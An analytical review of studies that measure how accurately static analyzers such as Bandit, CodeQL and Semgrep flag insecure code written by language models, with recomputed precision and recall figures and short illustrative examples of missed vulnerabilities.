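Bandit's best result comes from Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*. They used Bandit to compare ways of asking a model for secure code, and checked Bandit's output by hand on 315 snippets, with a kappa of 0.87 between the two. Two earlier comparisons were much less favourable. In one, Bandit found 62% of the insecure code, and in the other it can't have found more than about 15%. Much of the difference probably comes from how the reviewers labelled the code.

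### How Tony and colleagues checked Bandit

Tony and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write Python code for the 150 tasks in their LLMSecEval set, which covers 18 weakness classes. They put each task into seven prompt templates, ranging from a plain request to recursive criticism and improvement. For the audit, they drew 15 tasks at random and inspected the code each model wrote with each template (15 × 7 × 3 = 315 snippets).

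According to the appendix, the reviewers first searched each snippet for the 18 weaknesses without using Bandit's output. They marked a snippet as vulnerable if it lacked the protections that MITRE recommends or closely resembled MITRE's examples of vulnerable code. This is closer to a test for insecure practices than for exploitable vulnerabilities. Bandit had run with all its rules, so it also reported other weaknesses. The reviewers then checked those findings against MITRE's advice and added the ones they confirmed to their own results.

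Adding Bandit's confirmed findings to the manual results favours Bandit. Suppose a snippet creates a password with a predictable random-number generator, a weakness outside the 18 classes the reviewers looked for. The reviewers confirm the weakness if Bandit reports it and don't look for it if Bandit misses it, so the two sets of results agree either way. Outside the 18 classes, Bandit can therefore be marked down for false alarms but not for misses. By a count of the paper's tables, about 44% of Bandit's findings in the whole study were outside the 18, so this affects a large part of the comparison.

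### What the kappa of 0.87 can show

Tony and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Weighting only matters if there are more than two categories, so they probably compared the number of weaknesses in each snippet, although they don't say so. If the reviewers found two weaknesses, Bandit would then get partial credit for reporting one. But if Bandit reported one weakness and the reviewers found a different one, the counts would agree perfectly.

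The published 0.87 is also an average over the seven templates and three models. It presumably combines 21 kappas, each computed from only 15 snippets, and all of them use the same 15 tasks.

Even an ordinary kappa can't be converted into precision and recall, because it stays the same when the two raters are swapped. Suppose the reviewers call 40 of 100 snippets insecure, and Bandit flags 34 of those and no others. Bandit and the reviewers agree on 94 snippets, which gives a kappa of 0.87, with 100% precision and 85% recall. If Bandit instead flags 40 snippets and the reviewers call only 34 of those insecure, and no others, precision is 85% and recall is 100%, but kappa is still 0.87.

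If two raters give yes-or-no verdicts, a kappa of 0.87 means that precision and recall are both at least 77%. That lower limit doesn't apply to an average of weighted kappas, and it doesn't cover weaknesses that nobody looked for. The paper gives no counts of false positives or false negatives.

Tony and colleagues also checked CodeQL on C code. GPT-4 wrote C programs for the 67 tasks that suited the language, using all seven templates, and the team inspected 49 of the 469 programs. The average kappa was 0.82, and they call CodeQL's results "highly reliable". That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 49 programs, seven per template. CodeQL reported 100 weaknesses in the 469 programs, so a group of seven would contain one or two on average. If CodeQL flags one program in a group and the reviewers flag that one and another, the single disagreement lowers the group's kappa from 1 to 0.59.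 Three such groups and four in full agreement would average 0.82. If neither CodeQL nor the reviewers found anything in a group, its kappa is undefined, because the formula divides by zero.

### SecurityEval

Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, were among the first to compare analyzers and manual review on the same model-written code. They gave their 130 unfinished Python functions to GitHub Copilot and InCoder, an open model, and counted the completions that had the target weakness:

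| Completions with the target weakness, out of 130 | InCoder | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| **According to Bandit** | 12 (9%) | 14 (11%) |
| **According to CodeQL** | 20 (15%) | 24 (18%) |
| **According to manual review** | 88 (68%) | 96 (74%) |

Siddiq and Santos don't report how many completions both Bandit and the reviewers called insecure, so the table isn't enough to calculate Bandit's precision. But its counts show that, even if all of Bandit's flags were right, Bandit's recall was at most 12 ÷ 88 = 14% for InCoder and 14 ÷ 96 = 15% for Copilot. For CodeQL, the limits are 23% and 25%. A copy of the project's file list on Ecosyste.ms includes both Bandit's output and the manual results for InCoder, so a reader could count the overlap.

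These figures are so low partly because the tasks cover 75 weakness classes, many more than the analyzers have rules for. Gong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents*, used a version with 121 tasks and found that CodeQL had queries for the target weakness in only 67 of them. They could not determine Bandit's coverage.

Siddiq and Santos may also have undercounted Bandit's correct findings, because they checked automatically whether a warning had the same CWE number as the task. Bandit reports a password written into the code as CWE-259, but some tasks list the same mistake under the broader CWE-798. An exact match would count such a warning as a miss. Tony and colleagues treated the two numbers as one weakness. The choice of tasks may have helped CodeQL, since Siddiq and Santos adapted 36 of the 130 from examples in its documentation.

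### DeVAIC

Cotroneo, De Luca and Liguori (2024) give enough information in *DeVAIC* to calculate Bandit's precision and recall. They built an analyzer from 85 text-matching rules for Python. To compare it with existing tools, they gave 125 prompts to each of four assistants, Google Gemini, ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot. Three reviewers independently checked the 500 resulting snippets for any weakness. They disagreed on about 2%, settled those cases by discussion, and labelled 271 snippets (54%) vulnerable.

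Bandit's precision was 84% and its recall was 62%, which gives roughly this table:

| | Reviewers: insecure | Reviewers: secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bandit: flagged** | 168 | 32 | 200 |
| **Bandit: passed** | 103 | 197 | 300 |
| **Total** | 271 | 229 | 500 |

The accuracy calculated from the table also matches the published 73%. A benchmark that relied on Bandit would report 40% of the code as insecure instead of 54%. About a third of the snippets that Bandit passed were insecure. Kappa between Bandit and the reviewers, calculated from the table, is 0.47, far below the 0.87 that Tony and colleagues report. The studies used different code and different versions of kappa, but some of the gap must come from how the code was labelled. Cotroneo and colleagues' reviewers looked for every kind of weakness, whether or not Bandit had reported it, so all of Bandit's misses could count against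 it.

In Cotroneo and colleagues' audit, CodeQL had a precision of 85% and a recall of 39%, and Semgrep had 91% and 58%. The recall figures are close to Firouzi and Ghafari's (34% for CodeQL and 54% for Semgrep), but precision is much higher than their 67% and 52%. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers accepted only warnings about the target weakness, while Cotroneo and colleagues' reviewers accepted warnings about any weakness. The higher precision therefore supports the suspicion that many of the false positives in Firouzi and Ghafari's audit, especially Semgrep's, were correct warnings about other weaknesses. The larger share of insecure code in Cotroneo and colleagues' audit also raises precision, but for Semgrep it explains only a small part of the difference.

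Cotroneo and colleagues compared their own tool, DeVAIC, with its rivals, and DeVAIC did best, with 97% precision and 92% recall. They ran it before the manual review and don't say whether the reviewers had seen its verdicts. If the labels were biased towards those verdicts, Bandit's scores are probably too low. Cotroneo and colleagues also made a change that probably raised Bandit's recall. The assistant had left out the import statements, which load the libraries that the code uses, in 65 snippets. They added them before running the rival tools because, they say, tools that parse code have trouble without them.

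Precision can be far lower when a reviewer counts individual findings and accepts only exploitable flaws. In *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026*, an unreviewed single-author study on a tool-comparison website, Cankurt (2026) confirmed only 175 of 1,173 findings (15%) from five tools, including Bandit.

### Ranking prompts and models

Tony and colleagues acknowledge that Bandit may miss some weaknesses but say it is reliable enough to compare prompting techniques. As with the ICD, the ranking of techniques is right if Bandit misses the same share of weaknesses for each one. As further support, they report that CodeQL mostly agreed with Bandit about the best and worst techniques.

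The two tools' results differ more on the size of the effect. In GPT-4's code, recursive criticism and improvement reduced the number of weaknesses per snippet by 65% according to Bandit and 47% according to CodeQL. By CodeQL's count, the technique was barely better than asking the model to think step by step (0.34 weaknesses per snippet against 0.35). About 70% of the drop in Bandit's count came from one kind of finding, web applications that run in debug mode, which fell from 54 to 3. As with Bruni and colleagues' results, the real improvement may be smaller, because Bandit has a rule for this mistake.

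Siddiq and Santos also suggest that analyzers are useful for quick comparisons. In their study, Bandit, CodeQL and the reviewers all found more insecure code from Copilot than from InCoder. But with only two models to rank, they could have agreed by chance, and Bandit's ranking depended on a difference of two completions.

Cotroneo and colleagues' results allow a better test, because they give precision, recall and accuracy separately for each assistant. From these, the share of snippets that the reviewers and each tool called insecure can be calculated to within a point or two:

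| | Reviewers | Bandit | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google Gemini** | 58% | 46% | 26% |
| **ChatGPT** | 56% | 47% | 35% |
| **GitHub Copilot** | 56% | 40% | 15% |
| **Microsoft Copilot** | 48% | 30% | 24% |

Bandit correctly gave Microsoft Copilot the lowest rate of insecure code, but it overstated the gap with Gemini, at 16 points compared with the reviewers' 10. It also found a 7-point gap between ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, where the reviewers found almost no difference. CodeQL did worse, making GitHub Copilot look by far the safest of the four, with fewer than half as many flags as ChatGPT.

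The rankings differ mainly because recall varied between assistants. Bandit's recall ranged from 51% for Microsoft Copilot to 70% for Gemini, and CodeQL's from 26% for GitHub Copilot to 54% for ChatGPT. Recall may vary less between prompting techniques than between assistants, but an average kappa can't show this. To support their claim, Tony and colleagues would need to show that Bandit's errors were similar for each technique, but 15 snippets per technique and model are too few for that.

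### When any flag makes code vulnerable

Gong and colleagues gave the 121 SecurityEval tasks to four models and had four reviewers check the completions for the target weakness. They counted a completion as vulnerable if the reviewers, CodeQL or Bandit flagged it, which gave 369 vulnerable completions out of 484 (76%).

Under this rule, reviewers can't overturn a flag, so no flag can count as a false positive. Bandit's precision against these labels is therefore always 100%, and a tool that flagged code at random would get the same score under the same rule.

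The rule also raises recall. In the table rebuilt from Cotroneo and colleagues' results, the reviewers called 271 snippets insecure and Bandit wrongly flagged another 32. If a snippet counts as insecure when either the reviewers or Bandit called it insecure, 303 snippets are insecure and all 200 of Bandit's flags count as correct. Precision rises from 84% to 100%, recall from 62% to 66%, and the insecure-code rate from 54% to 61%.

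In Gong and colleagues' study, the rule made little difference to the rate. They also compared each tool with the reviewers alone, and found that the reviewers had rejected four of Bandit's flags and none of CodeQL's. The reviewers must therefore have called 365 of the 484 completions vulnerable, or 75%. Gong and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.8% for Bandit, dividing the four rejected flags by all 484 completions. Dividing by the number of secure completions (484 − 365 = 119), as is usual, gives 3.4%.

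The four rejected flags aren't enough to calculate Bandit's precision or recall, because Gong and colleagues don't say how many completions Bandit flagged. If it flagged 40, precision was 90% and recall was 10% (36 ÷ 365). If it flagged 200, precision was 98% and recall was 54% (196 ÷ 365).

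## Which weakness classes are mislabelled and why

An analyzer's overall recall can hide large differences between weakness classes. The clearest counts by class come from Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, who tested whether models write less secure code when a prompt mentions an industry such as banking or nuclear power. (They found no significant effect.)

The benchmark has nine Python tasks, each for a different weakness class. Six models wrote 4,152 programs for different versions of these tasks, and a program counted as vulnerable if Bandit or Semgrep reported anything. The tools flagged 515 programs, all answers to three of the tasks, and none of the roughly 2,800 answers to the other six.

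### Ninety programs that both tools passed

A flag rate of zero could mean the models wrote safe code or the tools can't detect the weakness. To find out which, the two authors drew 15 programs from each of the six classes, spread across models and prompt versions, and independently labelled all 90. They used a separate label for programs whose prompt couldn't produce the weakness.

| Weakness class | Task | Secure | Insecure but passed | Task mismatch |
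|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cross-site scripting (CWE-79)** | Display a user profile | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| **Weak cryptography (CWE-327)** | Hash a password | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| **Weak randomness (CWE-330)** | Generate a token | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| **SQL injection (CWE-89)** | Search a database | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| **Certificate validation (CWE-295)** | Fetch a web address | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hardcoded credentials (CWE-798)** | Retrieve data over a network | 15 | 0 | 0 |
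| **Total** | | 63 | 24 | 3 |

Each class has only one task, so the result of 14 of 15 applies to one request for a profile page, not to cross-site scripting in general. Its Wilson interval is 70–99%, and the interval for weak cryptography is 25–70%.

The last two rows show zeros because the reviewers found no programs with hardcoded credentials or missing certificate checks for the tools to miss. Bandit's and Semgrep's recall on these two classes is therefore untested.

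Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran call the overall figure, 24 ÷ 90 = 26.7%, a false-negative rate, but it is a false omission rate, the share of unflagged programs that were insecure. "False-negative rate" usually means the share of insecure programs that the tools missed, which in these six classes was 24 of 24, or 100%.

The difference is large across the whole benchmark. If 26.7% of the roughly 2,800 programs in the six classes are insecure, the tools missed about 740 insecure programs and flagged 515 programs. Even if every flag was correct, recall would be 515 ÷ (515 + 740) = 41%, and any misses in the other three classes would lower it further.

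The reviewers agreed on 75 of the 90 programs, for a kappa of 0.62, far below the 0.94 in Firouzi and Ghafari's audit. In all 15 disputes, one reviewer called the program secure and the other called it insecure. Most disputes concerned weak cryptography or cross-site scripting. Typical examples were passwords hashed with salted SHA-256 and web pages that escaped user input on only some code paths. The reviewers settled each case by discussion.

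The false omission rate depended heavily on how the reviewers settled their disputes in those discussions. It would have been about 18% if they had settled every dispute as secure, and about 35% if they had settled every one as insecure. The kappa of 0.62 is consistent with both reviewers independently calling 16 or 17 programs insecure, in which case they must have settled seven or eight of the disputes as insecure.

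### HTML built from strings

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to deliver a script to other visitors' browsers. This invented function resembles the disputed programs:

```python
from html import escape

def render_profile(name, bio=None):
    page = f"<h1>{escape(name)}</h1>"
    if bio:
        page += f"<p>{bio}</p>"
    return page
```

The `escape` function turns characters such as `<` into harmless text, so the name is safe. The biography is unsafe because a script entered there will run in the browser of anyone who views the profile.

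The code only joins pieces of text, as almost every Python program does, so it contains no dangerous call for a rule to match. Bandit can look for strings that resemble SQL statements because programs usually build them to send to a database. A similar rule for HTML would also flag every page built from constants or properly escaped values.

A data-flow query can't follow the biography from a visitor's request to the server's response because, as with `find_user`, the function only returns a string, and the code at both ends of the path doesn't exist yet. The reviewers called 14 of 15 programs insecure, so they presumably assumed that the values came from users and that the page would reach a browser. A reviewer who insisted on seeing the caller would have agreed with the tools.

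### A password hash that no list bans

The other disputed type of program looks more careful:

```python
import hashlib, os

def hash_password(password):
    salt = os.urandom(16)
    digest = hashlib.sha256(salt + password.encode()).digest()
    return salt + digest
```

The salt is a random value that gives two users with the same password different hashes. SHA-256 is also a sound algorithm, unlike MD5 and SHA-1, which Bandit's rules *B303* and *B324* report. But SHA-256 is so fast that someone who steals the database can test a huge number of guesses per second against each hash. Key stretching, which Python's `pbkdf2_hmac` function performs, slows this down by repeating the calculation many thousands of times.

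A rule that banned SHA-256 would flag every program that uses it to verify a downloaded file, where its speed is an advantage. To flag only password hashing, an analyzer has to identify what the program is hashing, perhaps from a variable name.

The CWE list may explain some of the disagreement between the reviewers. CWE-327 covers broken or risky cryptographic algorithms, while password hashes that are too quick to compute fall under CWE-916. A reviewer who looked strictly for CWE-327 could reasonably pass this function.

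### A check that doesn't work

Many websites send visitors to another page after they log in, using an address contained in the link. In an open redirect, an attacker changes that address, so that a link to a trusted site leads to a fraudulent one. GPT-4o's redirect check in the audit by Firouzi and Ghafari, which both CodeQL and Semgrep passed, was meant to prevent this. A simplified version of such a check is:

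```python
if re.match(r"https://example\.com", url):
    return redirect(url)
```

The pattern only checks how the address begins, so it accepts `https://example.com@evil.com`. This simplified version would also accept `https://example.com.evil.com`. Firouzi and Ghafari add that addresses with percent-encoded characters may also get through. The original code extracted the host name with `urlparse` but never checked it. Comparing that host name with `example.com` would have rejected both addresses above.

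The audit gives no reason why the tools passed the code, but they may have treated the check as protection. An analyzer can establish fairly easily that a check comes before a redirect. To determine whether the check works, it would have to work out which addresses match the pattern and how a browser interprets them. If it treated every check as ineffective, it would flag the correct version too.

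GPT-4o had the same difficulty. It often proposed this code as secure and recognised the remaining flaws only after the researchers mentioned redirect risks or percent-encoding.

### Flaws without a code pattern

Some flaws are missing rules about who may do what. *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends* (Khan, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, reports several. Khan had GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write 75 backends, the server side of web applications, for tasks such as user roles, file uploads and payments. Khan scanned them with Bandit and Semgrep, tested running copies with automatically generated requests, and then read and attacked 30 of them by hand.

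The manual review found 45 flaws in 22 of the 30 backends. (Khan chose the three best and three worst backends for each task, based on the automated results, so the 73% doesn't estimate the rate for all 75.) According to Khan, several backends with no automated findings failed the manual tests. Two by GPT-5.2 and one by DeepSeek let new users make themselves administrators. The DeepSeek flaw worked roughly like this:

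```python
class Account(BaseModel):
    name: str
    role: str

class SignUp(Account):
    password: str

@app.post("/signup")
def sign_up(form: SignUp):
    save_user(form.name, form.role, form.password)
```

`SignUp` describes what a visitor may send, and it inherits every field of `Account`, including `role`. A visitor who adds `"role": "admin"` to the request becomes an administrator. Security researchers call this mass assignment.

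If the field were called `city`, the same lines would be harmless. No rule about syntax or data flow can tell the two programs apart unless someone configures the analyzer to treat roles as privileged. The automated requests didn't reveal the flaw either, because the program's description of its input allows requests to set the role.

An analyzer has similar trouble with missing ownership checks. DeepSeek's backends repeatedly gave users access to data they should not have seen. A function that returns a record by its number may be safe for news articles but a serious flaw for invoices.

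Two correct steps can create a flaw if they run in the wrong order. One GPT-5.2 backend read and validated the whole request before it checked the sender's key, so Khan could crash it with a 500-megabyte request and no valid key. Another backend accepted only certain file types, but it relied on a header supplied by the sender to identify them. Khan uploaded a Windows program by leaving that header out.

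Single-function benchmarks give models few opportunities to make access-control mistakes, because most of the tasks have no accounts, roles or owners. Auditing such a benchmark therefore can't show how often static analyzers miss these mistakes in larger programs.

### Flags for pickle files and temporary directories

The benchmark that showed what Bandit and Semgrep miss also raises doubts about their warnings. Of the 515 programs flagged in the study by Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 410 were answers to one task, loading a configuration file. Models often used pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Loading a malicious pickle file can run code hidden in it and take over the program.

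Bandit has two rules for pickle. B301 matches calls that read pickle data, and B403 matches the line `import pickle`, whatever the program does next. B403 would therefore also flag a program that only writes pickle files, although such programs should be rare in a task about loading.

It is harder to tell who can change the configuration file. If only an administrator can, an attacker would already need to control the server. Reviewers would probably uphold nearly all of these flags if they count insecure practices, but to count exploitable vulnerabilities they would need to see how the program gets its file.

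It is unclear whether anyone checked the pickle flags. The audit of 90 programs excluded all flagged code. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran mention a separate spot check of 50 findings, of which 92% were true positives, but they don't describe how they chose the findings, what standard they applied or how many involved pickle. If they chose the findings at random, about 40 of the 50 probably involved pickle. All four false positives could then have been among the other ten, which would mean a precision of 60% outside the pickle task.

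A proper check matters because the flag count would fall from 515 to 105 without the pickle task. It would also be easy, since the code and findings are public. The 95 programs for that task that Bandit flagged and Semgrep passed would be a good place to start.

All 40 flags for path traversal came from Bandit's rule *B108*, which looks for hardcoded temporary directories such as `/tmp`. Using one can be risky because other users of the same computer can write there. Path traversal is a different weakness, in which an attacker chooses the file that the program opens.

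The study assigns *B108* to path traversal and then reports that 514 of the 515 flagged programs were flagged for their target weakness. These 40 count as matches because of that assignment. Some of them may also have a path traversal flaw, but the flag is not evidence of one. Bandit flagged 16% of the answers to this task with neutral prompts and 1.4% with industry prompts. That drop may reflect only a change in how often the models wrote `/tmp`.

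### The classes that CodeQL and CodeGuru flag most

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) compared CodeQL with Amazon's CodeGuru analyzer on answers to CyberSecEval's instruct prompts. The two tools flagged similar shares of the code. For OpenAI's o4-mini, CodeQL flagged 3.1% and CodeGuru 3.7%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the shares were 6.1% and 5.9%. The largest gap was for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 3.2% and 5.2%.

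Liu and colleagues conclude from these rates that CodeGuru detects vulnerabilities at least as well as CodeQL, but the rates don't show this, because a tool can also flag more code by raising more false alarms. They also had a stake in the answer, since they used CodeGuru to train their own model to write secure code.

The weakness classes that each tool reported most often differ more than the overall rates:

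| CodeQL | Count | CodeGuru | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused variable (CWE-563) | 26 | Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 51 |
| Error caught but ignored (CWE-390) | 16 | Weak hash (CWE-328) | 49 |
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 10 | Command injection (CWE-77, 78 and 88) | 46 each |
| Hardcoded passwords and keys (CWE-259, 321 and 798) | 9 each | Resource leaks (CWE-400 and 664) | 38 each |

CodeQL's two most common classes are mainly about code quality. A benchmark that treats every CodeQL finding as a vulnerability would count a program with an unused variable as insecure. The repeated counts of 9, 38 and 46 also suggest that the table counts one finding several times when its rule has several CWE numbers. In another of the paper's comparisons, CodeGuru covers 11 of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses and CodeQL covers 4, but a tool can cover more of that list by attaching more CWE numbers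 to the same rule.

Liu and colleagues then analysed the most frequent classes by hand. They conclude that CodeQL raises false alarms in its most common classes and that CodeGuru misses fewer weaknesses in its own most common classes. They support each conclusion with one example and don't say how many findings they read or how many of those were wrong.

One false alarm comes from a program by o4-mini that prevents a second copy of a process from starting. The program opens a file, locks it and stores the open file in a global variable that it never reads again. CodeQL reported the variable as unused. That is literally true, but while the variable refers to the file, Python keeps the file open and the lock stays in place. A developer who deleted the variable to silence the warning could break the program.

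In the same program, CodeGuru warned that the file might stay open, and Liu and colleagues count this warning as correct. It is correct if another process already holds the lock, because the function then returns without closing the file. But if the function gets the lock, the file has to stay open. A strict reviewer could therefore defend CodeQL's warning or reject part of CodeGuru's.

Their example of a miss by CodeQL is a function, flagged by CodeGuru, that builds a lookup key with SHA-1, an outdated hash algorithm. But the prompt had explicitly asked for SHA-1, and nothing in the code suggests that the key protects anything, which may be why CodeQL passed it. CodeQL reported CWE-916 (password hashes that are too easy to guess) eight times in this comparison, so it seems to have a rule that depends on what the program is hashing. If so, it might catch the salted SHA-256 function that Bandit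 and Semgrep pass.

### Causes of false alarms

The most detailed account of why CodeQL raises false alarms is not about AI-generated code. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, studied 110 Java projects with known vulnerabilities. They took the ten security queries with the most false alarms, reviewed 50 false alarms from each, and sorted all 500 by their main cause:

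| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **CodeQL missed a check or limit that makes the code safe** | 36.6% | A program deletes a dataset only after finding its name in a list of registered datasets |
| **Attackers can't reach the code in normal use** | 29.4% | An offline evaluation tool builds SQL queries from its own log files |
| **CodeQL misjudged who controls the data or sees the output** | 27.6% | Only administrators can call the function that copies a file |
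| **CodeQL missed the release of a lock** | 5.0% | A cleanup block always releases the lock |
| **The receiving function isn't dangerous** | 1.4% | Data flows into an internal stream, not a web page |

The shares describe this sample, not the warnings a typical developer sees. Each query contributed 50 cases, but the query for user input in log files produced 61% of the false paths and locations. The most common reason for its false alarms was that only a privileged user could trigger them. If the sample reflected how often each query fires, that cause, third in the table, would probably be the largest.

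The causes also vary by weakness class. Half of the false alarms for SQL injection were in tests, examples and other code that never runs in production. For path traversal, nearly half involved a check that CodeQL hadn't recognised. In the redirect example, CodeQL may have made the opposite mistake and accepted a check that didn't work.

An analyzer can report false positives and miss real vulnerabilities in the same class. CodeQL produced 3,567 false paths for path traversal in these projects, yet it found only 5 of the 52 known vulnerabilities that the query should cover. For cross-site scripting, it found 2 of 24.

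Khan's false alarms in model-written backends fit the first two causes fairly well. Semgrep flagged database queries as possible SQL injections even though the SQLAlchemy library kept the user's values separate from the SQL. Bandit reported weak random numbers in payment gateways that the models had written only to simulate successful and failed payments. Bandit also warned about servers that accept connections on every network interface, and Khan considered some of these warnings harmless because the backends ran inside isolated containers.

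The published percentages fit a total of 162 findings. Khan rejected 55 of them, so precision was 66% overall, 74% for DeepSeek's code and 53% for Gemini's. The container argument could lower these figures, because all the backends ran in containers. Of the 107 findings that Khan upheld, 33 are labelled CWE-605, the number Bandit gives to its warning about network interfaces. If Khan had rejected those 33 as well, overall precision would have been 74 ÷ 162 = 46%.

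False alarms on short completions probably have a different mix of causes. Reviewers can see a check that the analyzer missed if it is in the completion, but not a rule in another file that only administrators may call a function. A false alarm caused by such a hidden restriction would look like a real flaw or end up disputed. Missed checks may therefore make up a larger share of the false alarms that reviewers recognise, but no published audit has counted them.

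The causes of these false alarms are hard to fix even once they are known. Sajadi and colleagues rewrote the ten queries to recognise the patterns they had found. The new queries removed 82% of the 500 false alarms the team had reviewed, but only 16% of the reported paths and locations in the full set, and they lost 7 of 56 correct warnings. Many of the new rules name specific functions in individual projects. Benchmark authors who tune an analyzer on their own tasks will probably see a similar drop on other code.

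### Errors by weakness class

| Weakness class | Direction of error | Likely cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cross-site scripting** | Missed | HTML looks like ordinary string formatting | Moderate: 14 of 15 programs in the audit by Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, but only one task |
| **Weak password hashing** | Missed by Bandit and Semgrep | SHA-256 is a good choice for other purposes | Weak to moderate: 7 of 15 programs, one task, several disputes |
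| **Open redirect** | Missed by CodeQL and Semgrep | A check exists but doesn't work | Weak: one example, no error rate |
| **Missing authorization and mass assignment** | Missed by Bandit and Semgrep | The flaw depends on who should have access | Moderate that it happens: Khan found several cases. No error rate |
| **Insecure deserialization (pickle)** | Possibly over-flagged | Bandit's rules ignore who controls the file | Very weak: a spot check without results by class |
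| **Path traversal** | Flagged for the wrong reason by Bandit | A rule about `/tmp` stands in for path traversal | Moderate: follows from the rule, but no published labels |
| **SQL injection** | Over-flagged by Semgrep, occasionally missed | Safe library queries resemble unsafe ones | Weak: no count of false alarms, 1 miss in 15 programs |
| **Weak randomness** | Both | Risk depends on what the number is for | Weak: 2 misses in 15 programs, false alarms in simulated payments |
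| **Open network interfaces** | Over-flagged in containers | Risk depends on how the program is deployed | Weak: one reviewer, who upheld 33 such findings |
| **Unused variables** | Over-flagged by CodeQL | A code-quality rule counts as a security finding | Weak: one example from Liu and colleagues |
| **Hardcoded credentials** | No clear error | Passwords in code are easy to match | Moderate for precision: Khan upheld 40 findings. Recall untested |
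| **Certificate validation** | Unknown | No insecure programs in the sample | None |

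## Checking expert labels against working attacks

Precision and recall from a manual audit are only as accurate as the reviewers' labels, and a high kappa doesn't rule out mistakes that the reviewers share. A working attack can expose such a mistake. If an auditor runs a completion, gives it a malicious link and lands on the attacker's site, the code has an open redirect, even if every reviewer called it secure.

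A failed attack tells an auditor much less than a successful one. The code may be safe, but the auditor may also have tried the wrong input, the program may have crashed before it reached the flaw, or the test environment may lack a database needed to trigger it. A failed attack can therefore cast doubt on a label of "insecure" but not overturn it, whereas a successful attack can overturn a label of "secure" if it assumes no more access than the audit's criteria give an attacker.

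### What a security test observes

In *CWEVAL*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 119 tasks in five programming languages and scored the code only by running it. Their tests for SQL injection check whether the program's data is still intact. They set a time limit to test for denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker tie up a program with one request that takes a long time to process. For out-of-bounds access in C, they compile the code with AddressSanitizer, which reports such errors while the program runs.

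Each task also has a secure solution and at least one insecure solution, all of which do what the prompt asks. The secure solution must pass every security test, and the insecure one must fail at least one. Peng and colleagues therefore know that their tests detect at least one form of the flaw and that a correct program can pass them.

They use a CodeQL rule to explain why they avoid static analyzers. The rule looks for weak checks on web addresses by searching for certain operations, including `startswith` and `endswith`. It caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. This invented pair shows how a small difference can matter:

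```python
def check_a(url):
    return url.startswith("https://example.com")

def check_b(url):
    return url[:19] == "https://example.com"
```

Both functions accept `https://example.com.evil.com`, which belongs to the owner of evil.com. A rule that searches for `startswith` matches only `check_a`. A test that tries this address on each function catches both, because its result doesn't depend on how the check is written.

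However, the test reveals a flaw only if its list includes an address that exploits it. Both functions reject `https://evil.com`, so both would pass a test that tried only that address. Someone who doesn't know the `https://example.com@evil.com` trick won't include it in a test or notice the flaw when reviewing the code.

### A label that an attack can't settle

Reviewers can also err in the other direction and call a harmless pattern insecure. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, give an example of a vulnerability that CodeQL missed, which they identified by reading the code. The prompt asked for a function that runs a given backup script and logs the result. The important line in the model's answer was:

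```python
result = subprocess.run(['bash', script_name])
```

Dai and colleagues call this command injection (CWE-78) because the function runs the script without checking it for malicious commands. CodeQL did not flag the code with either its default or extended rules for that weakness.

Running an attack wouldn't clearly show who is right. The program passes the script's name to `bash` as a separate argument, so an attacker can't use the typical command injection of adding a second command after a semicolon. A harmful script supplied by a tester will run, but the prompt asks for a program that runs scripts, and most programs that met that request would run this one too. The label is defensible if strangers can choose the script, but if only an administrator can, it is hard to see what an attacker would gain.

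Debatable labels like this one lower an analyzer's measured recall. Dai and colleagues checked several tools by hand on completions from a model fine-tuned to write safer code. They give the sample size as 44, but their counts add up to 42. They called 21 completions insecure. Of these, CodeQL flagged 2, Bandit flagged 3, and another static analyzer, Bearer, flagged 9. Even if reviewers dropped 10 of CodeQL's 19 misses for being as debatable as the backup script, its recall would rise only from 10% to 18%.

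### Three benchmarks with different standards

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, the researchers compared analyzer verdicts with three different standards of insecurity. They ran Semgrep and Bandit on code that three open models had written for three sets of Python tasks:

- **BaxBench** consists of web backends. An application was insecure if at least one exploit succeeded against the running server.
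- **SecEvalPlus** consists of short functions. A program was insecure if it failed the benchmark's security tests.
- **RiskyPy** has no attacks or security tests. A language model, GPT-5.1, decided which programs were insecure.

The comparison covers only programs that worked, so broken code couldn't count as secure. The table leaves out one model's BaxBench results because only 12 of its applications worked.

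| | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BaxBench: DeepSeek-V4.1-flash** | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| **BaxBench: Qwen2.5-72B** | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% |
| **SecEvalPlus: DeepSeek-V4.1-flash** | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| **SecEvalPlus: Qwen2.5-72B** | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% |
| **SecEvalPlus: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B** | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
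| **RiskyPy: DeepSeek-V4.1-flash** | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |
| **RiskyPy: Qwen2.5-72B** | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% |
| **RiskyPy: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B** | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

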